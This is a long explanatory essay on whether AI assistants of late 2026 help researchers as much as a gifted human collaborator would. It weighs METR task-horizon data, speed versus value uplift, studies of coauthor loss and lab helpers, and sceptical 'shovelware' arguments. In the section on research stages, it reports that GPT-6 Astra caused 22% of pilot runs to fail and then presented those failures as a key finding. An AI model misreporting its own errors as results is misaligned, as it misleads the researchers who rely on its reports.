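# Do current AI assistants help a researcher as much as a highly gifted person would?

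## What the claim says and the three ways to read it

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text, analyse data and write software when asked in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text and then on practice problems. Anyone can use a strong one for a monthly subscription fee.

Some people think a current AI assistant helps a researcher roughly as much as a brilliant person on call would. For a doctoral student in ecology who has ten years of bird counts, a half-formed question about them and no colleague with much time to spare, that would be like having someone to read the literature, build the statistical model and spot the flaw in the sampling. Doubters argue that if thousands of researchers had gained a brilliant collaborator, people working alone should by now be producing far more ambitious work than they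 used to. Supporters reply that they are, or that something other than the models' ability is limiting the gain.

A *gifted helper* is a better standard for "brilliant" than a PhD. Such a helper is a person of rare general ability, roughly one in a thousand or rarer, who works for the researcher on whatever the researcher asks. AI companies have tended to use the degree as their standard. FlowingData (2025) summed up their sales pitch as a PhD assistant in your pocket, and passed on an objection from the biologist Claus Wilke, who thought that a doctorate takes tenacity more than exceptional intelligence. In his view, that summer's models had the tenacity but could not really reason, reflect on their own thinking or keep correcting their understanding of a topic at the edge of human knowledge. Whether or not he was right about the models, his objection shows that "PhD-level" is a poor proxy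 for rare ability.

### The assistants of December 2026

The strongest assistants now work as *coding agents*, which take a goal, write code, run it, read the error messages, correct the code and continue over many steps with little supervision. This matters outside software too, because so much research is done on computers. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) observed that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours each, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and that agents can now take on tasks of that size.

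Progress is usually measured by the length of task an agent can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The headline figure is the task length at which the model succeeds about half the time. Clark gives roughly six hours for the best model of 2025 and roughly twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of four months in the original data. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

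So AI agents can comfortably do a day's software work, and some runs last far longer. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an AI working on a single task for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. The task came from a benchmark in which models reproduce existing programs, which is much easier to check than most research. Agents also work in teams, and some criticise or fact-check what others produce.

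Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, is among the strongest AI assistants available to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged it worth having for hard, complex or long tasks but no better than the earlier Opus 5.5 for most everyday ones. Outside a subscription, it costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A token is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. METR (2026) concluded before release that its sibling model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

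Findings about these tools go out of date quickly. A 2025 trial tested assistants that could, at best, manage most of a working day's task. Even within 2026, the difference between assistants is large. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people speeding up a model-training script got as far in about 4.4 hours with Claude Fable 5 as others did in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

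### Three readings

"AI helps as much as a gifted person" can be a claim about the assistant, about the help, or about the researcher who gets it.

On the *ability reading*, the assistant is itself as able as a gifted person. The natural test is to have the model work alone and compare its results with people's. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this with technical and scientific benchmarks. On its scale, the best models passed skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, and are forecast to pass top performers in October 2027. That date already looks late for mathematics, where AI systems have settled problems that top performers had failed to solve.

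AI models do less well at ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results against the standard for employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and again none met the standard. An Epoch employee need not be a one-in-a-thousand person, so this counts against the ability reading, at least for work of that sort.

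On the *help reading*, the claim is that having an AI assistant adds as much to a researcher's output as a gifted person helping the same researcher would. The assistant doesn't have to be like that person. It could have odd gaps and still help as much if it made up for them elsewhere, for example by responding instantly or knowing something about every field.

On the *user reading*, the claim means that an ordinary person with AI performs like a gifted person. Whether that is true depends heavily on who the user is and what they are trying to do. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* notes that earlier studies found that AI's effect varied with the type of task, its difficulty and the user's skill, often with conflicting results.

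An example with invented numbers shows how these readings differ. Suppose a researcher alone produces 1 unit of good work a year, a gifted person in the same post would produce 4, and a gifted helper would bring the researcher up to 2.

- Suppose the assistant could produce 4 units if someone left it in charge of the project, but the researcher only uses it to tidy references and figures, and ends up at 1.1. The ability reading is true and the other two are false.
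- Suppose instead that the assistant would make a mess of any project it ran, but does the researcher's chores so fast that output rises to 2. Now only the help reading holds. The assistant is no genius and the researcher is still at half the gifted person's level.
- For the user reading to hold alone, change the project to one where the researcher's single weakness is mathematics. The assistant can't run this project either, but it supplies the mathematics and output rises to 4. A gifted helper would have supplied the mathematics and also a better question, for 5.

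One real case combines all of this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. The model built a website with a piece on each of the course's 35 major works. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, thinks this would have taken months of human work. Checks found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, the next was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model gave confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick had pointed it out.

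A gifted person would presumably have noticed without being told that the first version was joyless, which counts against the ability reading. The lapse hardly matters for the help reading, since fixing it took only a few messages. The user reading depends on Mollick having known what to complain about, since someone with less taste might have published the first version.

The argument about missing results concerns the help reading, because both sides appeal to what researchers produce with AI. Tests of a model working alone and trials of whether novices can reach expert level bear on that reading only indirectly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI alone, humans alone and humans with AI on the same research tasks. The AI-alone results would be evidence of the AI's ability, and the gap between humans with and without AI would show how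 much the assistant adds. Finding out whether a gifted person adds more would require another group of researchers, each helped by a gifted person.

### Uplift, in speed and in value

*Uplift* is a person's output with AI divided by what their output would be without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain, and 2 means a doubling. It is hard to decide what counts as output, because people do different things with their time when they have AI.

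*Speed uplift* is how many times longer a person's current AI-assisted tasks would take without AI. *Value uplift* is how many times more valuable the person's total work is with AI, taking into account that AI changes which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher has an assistant build an interactive dashboard for a data set. This takes one hour and would have taken 16 by hand, so the speed uplift on that task is 16. But the dashboard is worth only about as much to the project as 1.1 hours of ordinary work, so the researcher would never have built it by hand. If the other 39 hours of the week go as before, the week's work is worth 40.1 ordinary hours instead of 40, and the value uplift is barely above 1.

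Now suppose the researcher starts building eight dashboards a week. The week's tasks would have taken 160 hours without AI (32 of ordinary work and 128 of dashboards), so speed uplift over the whole week is 4. Value uplift is 1.02.

METR (2026) calls such work a "Cadillac task", meaning something a person does only because AI has made it take so little effort. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe how one of them began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But he had built almost no apps before, which was itself evidence that they were worth little relative to the effort they had required.

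The same work shows where value uplift has to lie. Economists meet this problem when they measure the cost of living, since shoppers change what they buy as prices change, and the bounds carry over:

uplift on the old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift

The left-hand term is how much faster a person could do the tasks they did before AI. It understates the gain in value because it ignores the benefit of shifting towards tasks that AI has sped up. Speed uplift overstates the gain because it counts all the time the new tasks would have taken without AI, as though the person would have done them anyway. In METR's illustration, an engineer divides the day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which AI cuts from five hours each to one. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes.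 With AI, the engineer could do the old tasks 1.67 times as fast, the new tasks would have taken 3 times as long without it, and the value of the day rises by a factor of 2.24.

The inequality assumes that people divide their time to get the most of what they want, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. Neither assumption is safe, because people also use new tools for fun or to learn them, and they misjudge how much time they save. Still, speed figures are best treated as upper limits on productivity gains. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that a coding agent sped up seven of its technical staff by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave it, but the analyst added that the true gain in productivity was probably much lower. For this reason, METR's later survey of technical workers asked about speed and value separately.

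Measuring speed can also miss some of a helper's value. A gifted person who talks the researcher out of a hopeless question in the first week hasn't sped up any task, but may have doubled the value of the year's work. An AI assistant that did this should get equal credit.

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI increases the value of one researcher's labour, with computing power and other resources held fixed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes serial from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 3 is as useful as every researcher doing everything three times faster, while a parallel uplift of 3 is as useful as having three times as many researchers. Hiring a gifted helper is closer to parallel uplift, and someone has to brief the new person and divide up the work.

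Researcher uplift also does not translate directly into faster progress for a field. AI research, for example, depends on computing power as well as researchers. Kwa cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to serial uplift to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stayed the same, making each researcher 2.83 times as productive would speed up progress only 1.77 times. A field moving less than twice as fast may therefore contain researchers whose own productivity has risen by much more.

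### What "general" covers

The claim is about research in general, which can mean research across many fields. People's abilities also vary from field to field. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* remarks that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but only fairly smart when deciding where to have lunch. But a gifted helper moved to an unfamiliar subject would learn it, and an assistant that was superb at code and useless for history would not be a general helper, however much it helped programmers. Mollick's trials are informative here because they cover such different tasks. Besides the Auden course, Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard into a games console from a single prompt and drew up a business plan that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students.

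The other meaning is help at every stage of a project: choosing the question, reading earlier work, designing the study, carrying it out, interpreting the results and writing them up. For AI research alone, Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Chan and colleagues point out that most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out stages such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

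An assistant that helps at one stage of research can cause problems at the next. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in the tests by Hong and colleagues, it set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Models in these tests generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. One task, making basic charts, had to be removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that task.

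## How much a highly gifted collaborator adds to someone's research

People who compare an AI assistant with a brilliant collaborator rarely estimate how much the collaborator would add. Studies of scientists suggest that exceptional people add much less to someone else's work than people guess they produce themselves. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) quotes two such guesses. A Google vice president thought one top engineer was worth at least 300 average ones, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook put the ratio at 100.

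Without a direct test, any estimate of how much a highly gifted collaborator adds has to rely on indirect evidence: what gifted people produce on their own, what happens to scientists who lose an eminent coauthor, and what ordinary students and postdocs add to a laboratory.

### What gifted people produce on their own

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth follows people who did extremely well as children on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) tracked 320 of them to about age 38. Before turning 13, each had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or at least 630 on the verbal part. Either score put a child in the top 1 in 10,000 for reasoning ability, while a gifted helper needs to be only in the top 1 in 1,000.

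Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) reported in *Top 1 in 10,000* that ten years after the test, these people were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the expected rate. In their early thirties, 44% held a doctorate, counting medical and law degrees, compared with about 2% of the general population. By age 38, 15% of them (49 people) had patents in science or technology, compared with a base rate of about 1%. In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel et al. (2016) found similar outcomes for a second group of 259 equally gifted children, from a Duke University programme. By age 40, 37% of them had doctorates and 9% had patents.

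Their research output is less striking. The figures that Kell and colleagues give for science, engineering, mathematics and medicine add up to 392 refereed papers, written by at most 59 of the 320 people. Rare ability made a research career much more likely, but most of the group did other work, many of them in law, business or medical practice.

A gifted helper should also be compared with the trained person a researcher would otherwise hire, rather than with the general population. About 23% of people in the top 1% of ability hold doctorates, and the rate is roughly double that among the top one in ten thousand.

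A few scientists produce a very large share of scientific output. Oettl cites Alfred Lotka's classic finding that the top 6% of physicists write more than half of all papers, which makes them at least eight times as productive as the average. In GenBank, a database of genetic sequences, the top 0.75% of contributors account for almost 17% of contributions, about 23 times the average per person.

It is unclear how much of this unevenness comes from talent. *The European research elite* (2025), a study of highly productive academics in 11 countries, found that academics' institutions explained little about which of them were highly productive. It suggests this may support the "sacred spark" theory, that some people have a strong inner drive to do research wherever they work. Kwiek (2018), in *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems*, studied the top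 tenth of Polish academics and stressed that small differences in talent can grow into large differences in success, because early success brings rewards.

Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, combined records for 78,802 academics at 262 American universities. They concluded that elite universities publish more largely because their staff have more funded students and postdocs. Part of their evidence, as *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes it, came from pairs of mid-career researchers, one of whom moved to a place with more of this labour and the other to a place with less. So some of the eightfold gap between top and average physicists probably reflects how many helpers each had, rather than ability.

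### Losing an eminent collaborator

Sudden deaths can help show how much eminent scientists add to their collaborators' research, because they end collaborations for reasons unrelated to the survivors' work. Simply comparing scientists who work with eminent colleagues to scientists who don't would be misleading, because good scientists choose each other. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while active in research, and followed 5,267 of their coauthors at American medical schools. They matched almost every coauthor to a similar scientist whose eminent coauthor had not died. To adjust for quality, they weighted each paper by how often other scientists cite the average article in its journal.

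After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group, or by about 5% if papers written with the star are excluded. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and their output never recovered. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned invented dates of death to the matched scientists' coauthors and found no effect.

The coauthors seem to have lost mainly a source of ideas. The fall was no larger when the star was well connected to the panels that award federal research grants. It was larger when the star's work was highly cited, and for coauthors who worked on similar problems. For the quarter of coauthors whose work was closest to the star's, the paper's estimate is a fall of 12.2%.

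*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) studies how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists affected the colleagues who stayed. In 1933 and 1934, the government dismissed 13.6% of the physicists, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3% of the mathematicians at German universities, mostly because they were Jewish. Physicists who lost a coauthor of average quality became 12.5% less productive, and chemists 16.5% less, but only if they had published with that coauthor in the previous four years.

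*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012), the published version of the research, found that losing colleagues in the same department, or even in the same speciality within it, had no detectable effect, including when those colleagues were of very high quality. Scientists apparently gained nothing from brilliant colleagues they didn't work with. Doctoral students depended more on their departments. Among mathematics students affected by the same dismissals, a one-standard-deviation rise in the quality of the professors raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points.

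How helpful the collaborator is to others also matters. Oettl studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died, and measured each immunologist's helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked them in the acknowledgements of papers. When a scientist who was both helpful and highly productive died, coauthors' quality-weighted output fell by 16% relative to the change after an ordinary scientist's death. When the scientist was helpful but of average productivity, it fell by 14%. The deaths of productive scientists who were not especially helpful had no clear effect.

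Coauthors who lost a helpful scientist kept up their number of papers relative to the comparison group, but published in less prominent journals. The decline was largest when the scientist had given comments, criticism and advice. There was no statistically clear decline when the scientist was known for technical assistance, perhaps because it is easier to find someone else to run an assay than someone who can see what is wrong with an argument.

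We can convert these losses into gains. If a researcher's output falls by 8.2% when a collaborator leaves, then having the collaborator multiplied that output by 1 ÷ 0.918, or about 1.09.

| Collaborator lost | Fall in output | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Eminent life scientist (Azoulay and colleagues) | 8.2% | 1.09 |
| Average coauthor in physics (Waldinger) | 12.5% | 1.14 |
| Average coauthor in chemistry (Waldinger) | 16.5% | 1.20 |
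| Helpful immunologist of average productivity (Oettl) | 14% | 1.16 |
| Helpful and highly productive immunologist (Oettl) | 16% | 1.19 |

A yardstick of 1.1 or 1.2 would therefore have some basis, but it would measure the wrong kind of help, because none of these collaborators worked for the researcher. The stars in *Superstar Extinction* had an average of 47 coauthors each. The typical pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them about nine years before the star died. Even so, the death reduced the coauthors' output by 5 to 8%. Someone who spent every working day on the researcher's problems should add a good deal more.

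The output lost when a collaborator dies probably understates what the collaboration had been worth, because the survivor keeps the methods and ideas learned from that person and can look for someone else to work with. Coauthors who had written ten or more papers with the star seem to have done this, since their output without the star rose by about 6%, although that estimate is imprecise.

Other considerations would lower the estimate. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that part of the effect came from influence an eminent coauthor may have with journal editors, which a clever assistant would lack. Eminence is also not the same as rare ability. The stars came from the most accomplished 5% or so of life scientists, chosen for things like citations, grants and prizes. Still, the difference between occasional contact and full-time work seems by far the largest problem, so 1.1 to 1.2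 is better treated as a floor.

### What students and postdocs add to a laboratory

Students and postdocs are closer to the yardstick in one respect: they work on a senior researcher's projects nearly full time. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked 398 heads of British life-science groups how many people they had, then counted the papers each head had published over five years. The average group had 7.3 people, including its head, and published 22 papers. Groups of the same size differed widely in output, and size explained less than 20% of the variation. Two more complicated formulas did not fit significantly better than a straight line:

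papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (number of members besides the head)

On this line, the first helper raises a lone researcher's output from 10.1 papers to 12.0, a factor of 1.19. Postdocs added more than doctoral students. The average number of citations per paper hardly changed with group size, so the extra papers were about as good as the others.

The estimate depends on the choice of curve. Cook and colleagues also fitted one in which output rises with group size to the power 0.57, so going from one person to two multiplies output by 2^0.57, or about 1.48. Either figure could be wrong about how much helpers raise output, because successful scientists attract the money to hire more people.

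Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2010), in *Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, dealt with that problem by using changes in student numbers that were unrelated to a department's quality. For example, China lifted its restrictions on studying in the United States in 1984, which sent more students to departments that already drew on that region. The study covered 100 American universities in 23 fields of science and engineering from 1973 to 1998. In a summary for VoxEU, they estimated that each additional foreign doctoral student added 0.97 papers a year to the department's output and each additional American student added 0.84, a difference that was not statistically significant.

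That comes to between four and five papers over five years, more than twice the British figure. Students whose numbers had changed for reasons unrelated to money published about twice as much per person as students who came because their families could newly afford it. The first group should have been better selected.

A whole research group can account for most of a senior scientist's papers. In fields where group work is normal, academics published 1.92 papers a year with junior members of their groups and 0.74 without them, according to Physics World's report on a study by Zhang and colleagues. If none of the joint papers would have existed without the group, the group multiplied the academic's output by 3.6. The true figure must be lower, since an academic with no group would have spent that time on other papers.

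### A range for the yardstick

We can roughly estimate what a gifted helper adds from what an ordinary helper adds. We assume that an established researcher working alone would publish 10.1 papers in five years, and that an ordinary helper would add either 1.9 papers, as in Britain, or 4.5, about the middle of the American estimates. We then assume that a gifted helper would add either two or five times as many papers as an ordinary one. The uplift is the researcher's total with the gifted helper divided by 10.1.

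| | Gifted helper adds twice as much | Gifted helper adds five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helper adds 1.9 papers | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary helper adds 4.5 papers | 1.9 | 3.2 |

This gives a range of about 1.4 to 3.2, and 2 is a reasonable single figure. The factor of two comes from the better-selected doctoral students. The factor of five is a guess, set well above two but below the eightfold gap between top and average physicists, because some of that gap comes from having more help and from the rewards of early success.

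The range also rests on the assumptions that the helper works full time and has already learned the field, that the British and American figures can be combined although they come from different periods and count papers differently, and, most importantly, that a paper is a fair unit of value. The last assumption is probably the weakest, because Oettl found that helpful scientists affected the quality of their coauthors' papers more than the number. A gifted helper who improved the researcher's questions could be worth more than these figures suggest, while one whom the researcher found hard to brief would be worth less.

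The estimate also depends on who gets the help. A doctoral student's own output may be nearer to 1.9 papers in five years than to 10.1. A gifted helper who added 3.8 papers would then triple it, although a student could usually give the helper less direction. One more person, however gifted, adds proportionally much less to the output of an established scientist with a large group.

So the answer can depend on which kind of human collaborator the AI is compared with. Suppose a well-run study found that an assistant made researchers' work 1.3 times as valuable. The assistant would have added three times as much as an occasional eminent coauthor (1.1 times) but less than a third as much as a full-time gifted helper (2 times).

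Real figures show something similar. Of the seven METR staff members described earlier, the one who sped up least completed the tasks they gave a coding agent about 1.5 times as fast. Speed uplift is normally an upper limit on value uplift, so the agent's value uplift for that person could have exceeded a yardstick of 1.1 but could hardly have matched one of 2.

The argument from missing results also depends on the higher estimate. If a brilliant collaborator adds only a tenth to a researcher's output, 1,000 researchers with equally good AI assistants would produce what 1,100 produced before. That increase would be easy to miss among the ordinary changes in how much people publish, and we shouldn't expect it to bring a wave of astonishing solo projects. If the collaborator doubles a researcher's output, the effect of widespread use of an equally helpful assistant should be hard to overlook,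 unless something else is holding the work back. Doubling is also closer to what most people would mean by having a brilliant person working for them.

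## Three answers and the reasoning behind each

People tend to give one of three answers when asked whether an AI assistant helps a researcher as much as a highly gifted person would. Some think assistants fall well short, mainly because they don't see the extra research that such help should produce. Others think assistants already match a gifted person, or soon will. The rest think the comparison is misleading, because an assistant is far better than any person at some things and far worse at others, and because a lack of ability is often not what holds research back.

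### Assistants fall short

The argument from missing results first concerned programmers, who had useful AI tools before most other people did. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' promises, remarked that an elephant walking through snow ought to leave tracks, meaning that a large effect should be easy to see. Early studies of AI coding tools had found only modest effects.

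In March 2025 someone put the question to an online forum whose members follow AI closely. Coding assistants had been around for about two years, and some developers said they were now five or ten times as productive. Yet the questioner had seen no rush of new features in everyday software. Even the AI companies, which presumably employed the most skilled users, mostly offered a chat window that accepted uploaded files. An AI-run search for projects that existed because of the tools found almost nothing except a conversion of old COBOL code. The questioner guessed that the real productivity gain was 10–30%.

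The argument runs like this:

1. Many people who make software now use AI.
2. If AI multiplied their output several times over, there would be far more finished software, or at least some projects that nobody could have built so quickly before.
3. Neither has appeared.
4. So AI does not multiply their output several times over.

The programmer Judge (2025) published the best-known version that September in *Where's the Shovelware?* Shovelware is low-quality software that people produce in bulk. Looking for it is clever because making it takes no taste or business sense, so if AI had made programming much easier, bad software should have multiplied first.

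Judge had been enthusiastic about AI and had recently told someone it made him about 25% faster. Then he read METR's 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up by 20% when it had slowed them down by 19%. So Judge ran a trial on himself. For each task, he estimated how long the coding would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed the work. After six weeks, AI appeared to have slowed him down by a median of 21%. Chance could easily have produced that difference, and he estimated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting.

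This is weak evidence that AI slowed Judge down, but better evidence against a large gain, since a doubling of speed should have stood out even in six weeks of noisy data. Assigning tasks by coin flip was important because he might otherwise have given AI the tasks he expected to go well. But Judge was only one programmer, using the tools of mid-2025. He also tested only tasks he would have done anyway, so even a precise result would have given only a lower limit on value uplift.

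Judge also charted software releases. According to OSnews, a technology news site, he looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, the games store Steam, new GitHub projects and web domain registrations. He called the charts "flat at best" and thought nobody could tell from them when AI coding had become common.

Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected within a week that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when he thought the tools had become worth using. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, puts the turning point even later, in November 2025, when he thinks the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 took coding agents from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. Santo (2026) had found Judge's question compelling in autumn 2025, but by February 2026 was announcing, in *The shovelware cometh*, the flood of shovelware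 that Judge had failed to find.

Judge's charts are therefore weak evidence about the assistants of December 2026. But the same argument can be made with newer figures and in other fields. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) applies it to economics, where the number of new papers had not exploded either, despite the excitement about using AI for research.

#### How much extra output to expect

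Suppose that everyone who makes software produced the same amount before AI. A share *a* of them now produce *U* times as much, and the rest carry on as before. Compared with its old level,

total output = 1 + a(U − 1)

If 20% of makers triple their output, the total is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 times what it was.

| Share of makers who gain | Their output doubles | Their output triples | Their output rises tenfold |
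|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

A 40% rise over two years is about 18% a year, which is easy to mistake for ordinary growth. A minority could therefore be making large gains even if the charts look fairly unremarkable.

The formula also gives the largest gain consistent with the charts. Suppose the charts rule out a rise of more than 10%. If half of all makers use AI seriously, they can be producing at most 1.2 times as much as before, on average. If only 5% do, they could be producing three times as much. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence about how many people use the tools seriously rather than having just tried them.

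Two of the formula's assumptions make it predict too little. If the people who took up AI were already the most prolific, *a* should be their share of output, which is larger than their share of the headcount. The formula also ignores newcomers. Someone who had never written a program and now releases three adds to the total, but has no earlier output for the formula to multiply. AI should have produced many such newcomers, so flat charts were more surprising than the table suggests.

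Total output is also a poor way to detect a huge gain among a few people. If 1% of makers became ten times as productive, total output would rise by only 9%, but those people's own work should look extraordinary. The forum question allowed for this because it was a request for any project that had appeared suspiciously fast. Someone who believed in tenfold gains should have been able to name some.

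A different reply is that much of what people make with AI never reaches a store. *Evolving Thoughts on AI* (2026) holds that building and maintaining systems is as hard as ever, but praises AI for making it worthwhile to build the software equivalent of a woodworker's jig, a tool made for one workshop and often used only once. Others use the time they save to improve quality. One developer could build screen mock-ups about five times faster with AI, but spent as long on them as before because each went through more rounds of improvement. Counts of releases miss both kinds of gain, although many of the throwaway tools may be "Cadillac tasks" that add little value.

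#### Why good work on tasks may not add up to a project

Even if assistants do individual tasks very well, people might not produce more ambitious work. Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company behind Google Docs, explains why in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (late 2025) by comparing two things he helped to build.

The first version of Google Docs, then called Writely, took three people about four months, or roughly one person-year. They could hold the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Newman's next company, Scalyr, spent about 100 person-years on a system for searching huge volumes of records from web applications. Fixing its faults one at a time would have been hopeless. Someone had to look over a month of faults and find the single change that would prevent a whole category of them. Midway through, the largest customer left. After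 months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was what had been a minor detail of the original idea, and spent several years building on it.

Newman thinks the skills he used on Writely would have been useless for much of this, and sometimes harmful. Large projects require people to find the few relevant details in a mass of information, to keep learning about the particular system, and to notice where their own methods keep failing. He thought AI lacked all three abilities. Each task also teaches the person doing it something about the rest of the project. If a separate agent does each task and then forgets it, the project loses those lessons.

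Newman made a rough forecast from METR's measure of task length. In late 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people two hours. Getting from there to 100 person-years takes about 16 doublings, which at seven months each would take until early 2035. But progress has been faster than that. Starting from about twelve hours in early 2026, with the more recent doubling time of four months, gives late 2030. Newman warned against relying too heavily on a single graph.

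A researcher who commented on the essay made the good counterargument that research projects at AI companies are much smaller than large software systems, so they should be easier to automate. They typically last three or four months and rarely more than nine. Many academic projects are also closer in size to Writely than to Scalyr.

Newman's argument is also a stronger objection to the claim that AI could run a project than to the claim that it can help with one. A researcher who understands the whole project can give the assistant the information it needs for each task. But this takes time, and a gifted person would need less briefing each month.

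By mid-2026, people who held this view were conceding a lot. O'Bryant (2026), in *2x, not 10x*, says that assistants are now very good at writing code when the user can state a goal that is easy to check, such as a button that does a particular thing, and that this might even amount to a twofold gain. But he says they still can't reliably judge whether the code could be organised more maintainably, or whether a document contains the right information and nothing else. O'Bryant expects further model improvements to matter less than the recent ones, which made assistants reliable enough to try something, check it and try again without supervision.

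O'Bryant meant "2x" to correct the enthusiasts, but a factor of two is also a reasonable estimate of how much a full-time gifted helper increases a researcher's output. If the same doubling applied to the value of research as a whole, O'Bryant, though a sceptic, would have conceded that AI assistants help as much as a highly gifted person would.

### Assistants already match a gifted helper, or soon will

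The economist Noah Smith makes the boldest case, arguing in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in early 2026 that superintelligence had already arrived. Long before language models, computers could calculate and remember far better than any person, but they could not use language, recognise loose patterns or handle concepts. Language models added these abilities at roughly human level, and Smith thinks the combination can do things no human can, such as read the literature of a whole field in a few minutes and extract many of its main conclusions. In his view, an AI can also be an expert in every subject at once, and it never needs a break.

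On this view, an assistant can be more useful than a gifted person without having better judgement. Smith suspects that its taste and intuition may never get much beyond the human level. It adds breadth and stamina, which a human helper is short of. A theoretical physicist who replied to the essay described asking a model whether a concept existed in other disciplines and getting a list of fields that used the same idea under different names. Even a brilliant helper could hardly do that, because nobody has read widely enough.

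Smith's main evidence came from mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and AI tools had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved in a few months. The tools had mostly found existing results that people had overlooked, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. Terence Tao, whom Smith quotes, saw this as a new way of doing mathematics, in which people work for months on a few hard problems while an AI can go through a thousand and solve the easy ones. AI systems have since settled much harder problems, which strengthens this part of Smith's case.

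It is less clear that all this helps a researcher more than a gifted person would. Tao compared the AI of early 2026 to a junior co-author happy to do tedious work, which is some way below the standard of a highly gifted person. A gifted helper would also have a computer, and so would already have its speed and memory. And Smith admitted that it was "not clear yet" whether AI was speeding up science. Publications had risen sharply, but many of the extra ones seemed low in quality.

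#### A sceptic who changed his mind

Reports from people who had expected little are more persuasive. John Wentworth works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In 2024 he and a collaborator were trying to hand a task to a language model about once a day. It worked best as a better search engine, and it could also write useful code by combining known pieces. It was almost useless for anything new, because its sentences sounded relevant but made no sense.

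Some people suggested that the pair were bad at using the tools. The pair invited one of these critics to watch a coding session, and he concluded that their problems were harder than his own. In 2025 Wentworth still thought that heavy users of AI, like people who were always on their phones, were mostly moving backwards.

In 2026 he reported that AI had begun to speed up his work substantially. He had spent months on interpretability experiments, which study what happens inside a trained model, and a coding agent now wrote all the code for them.

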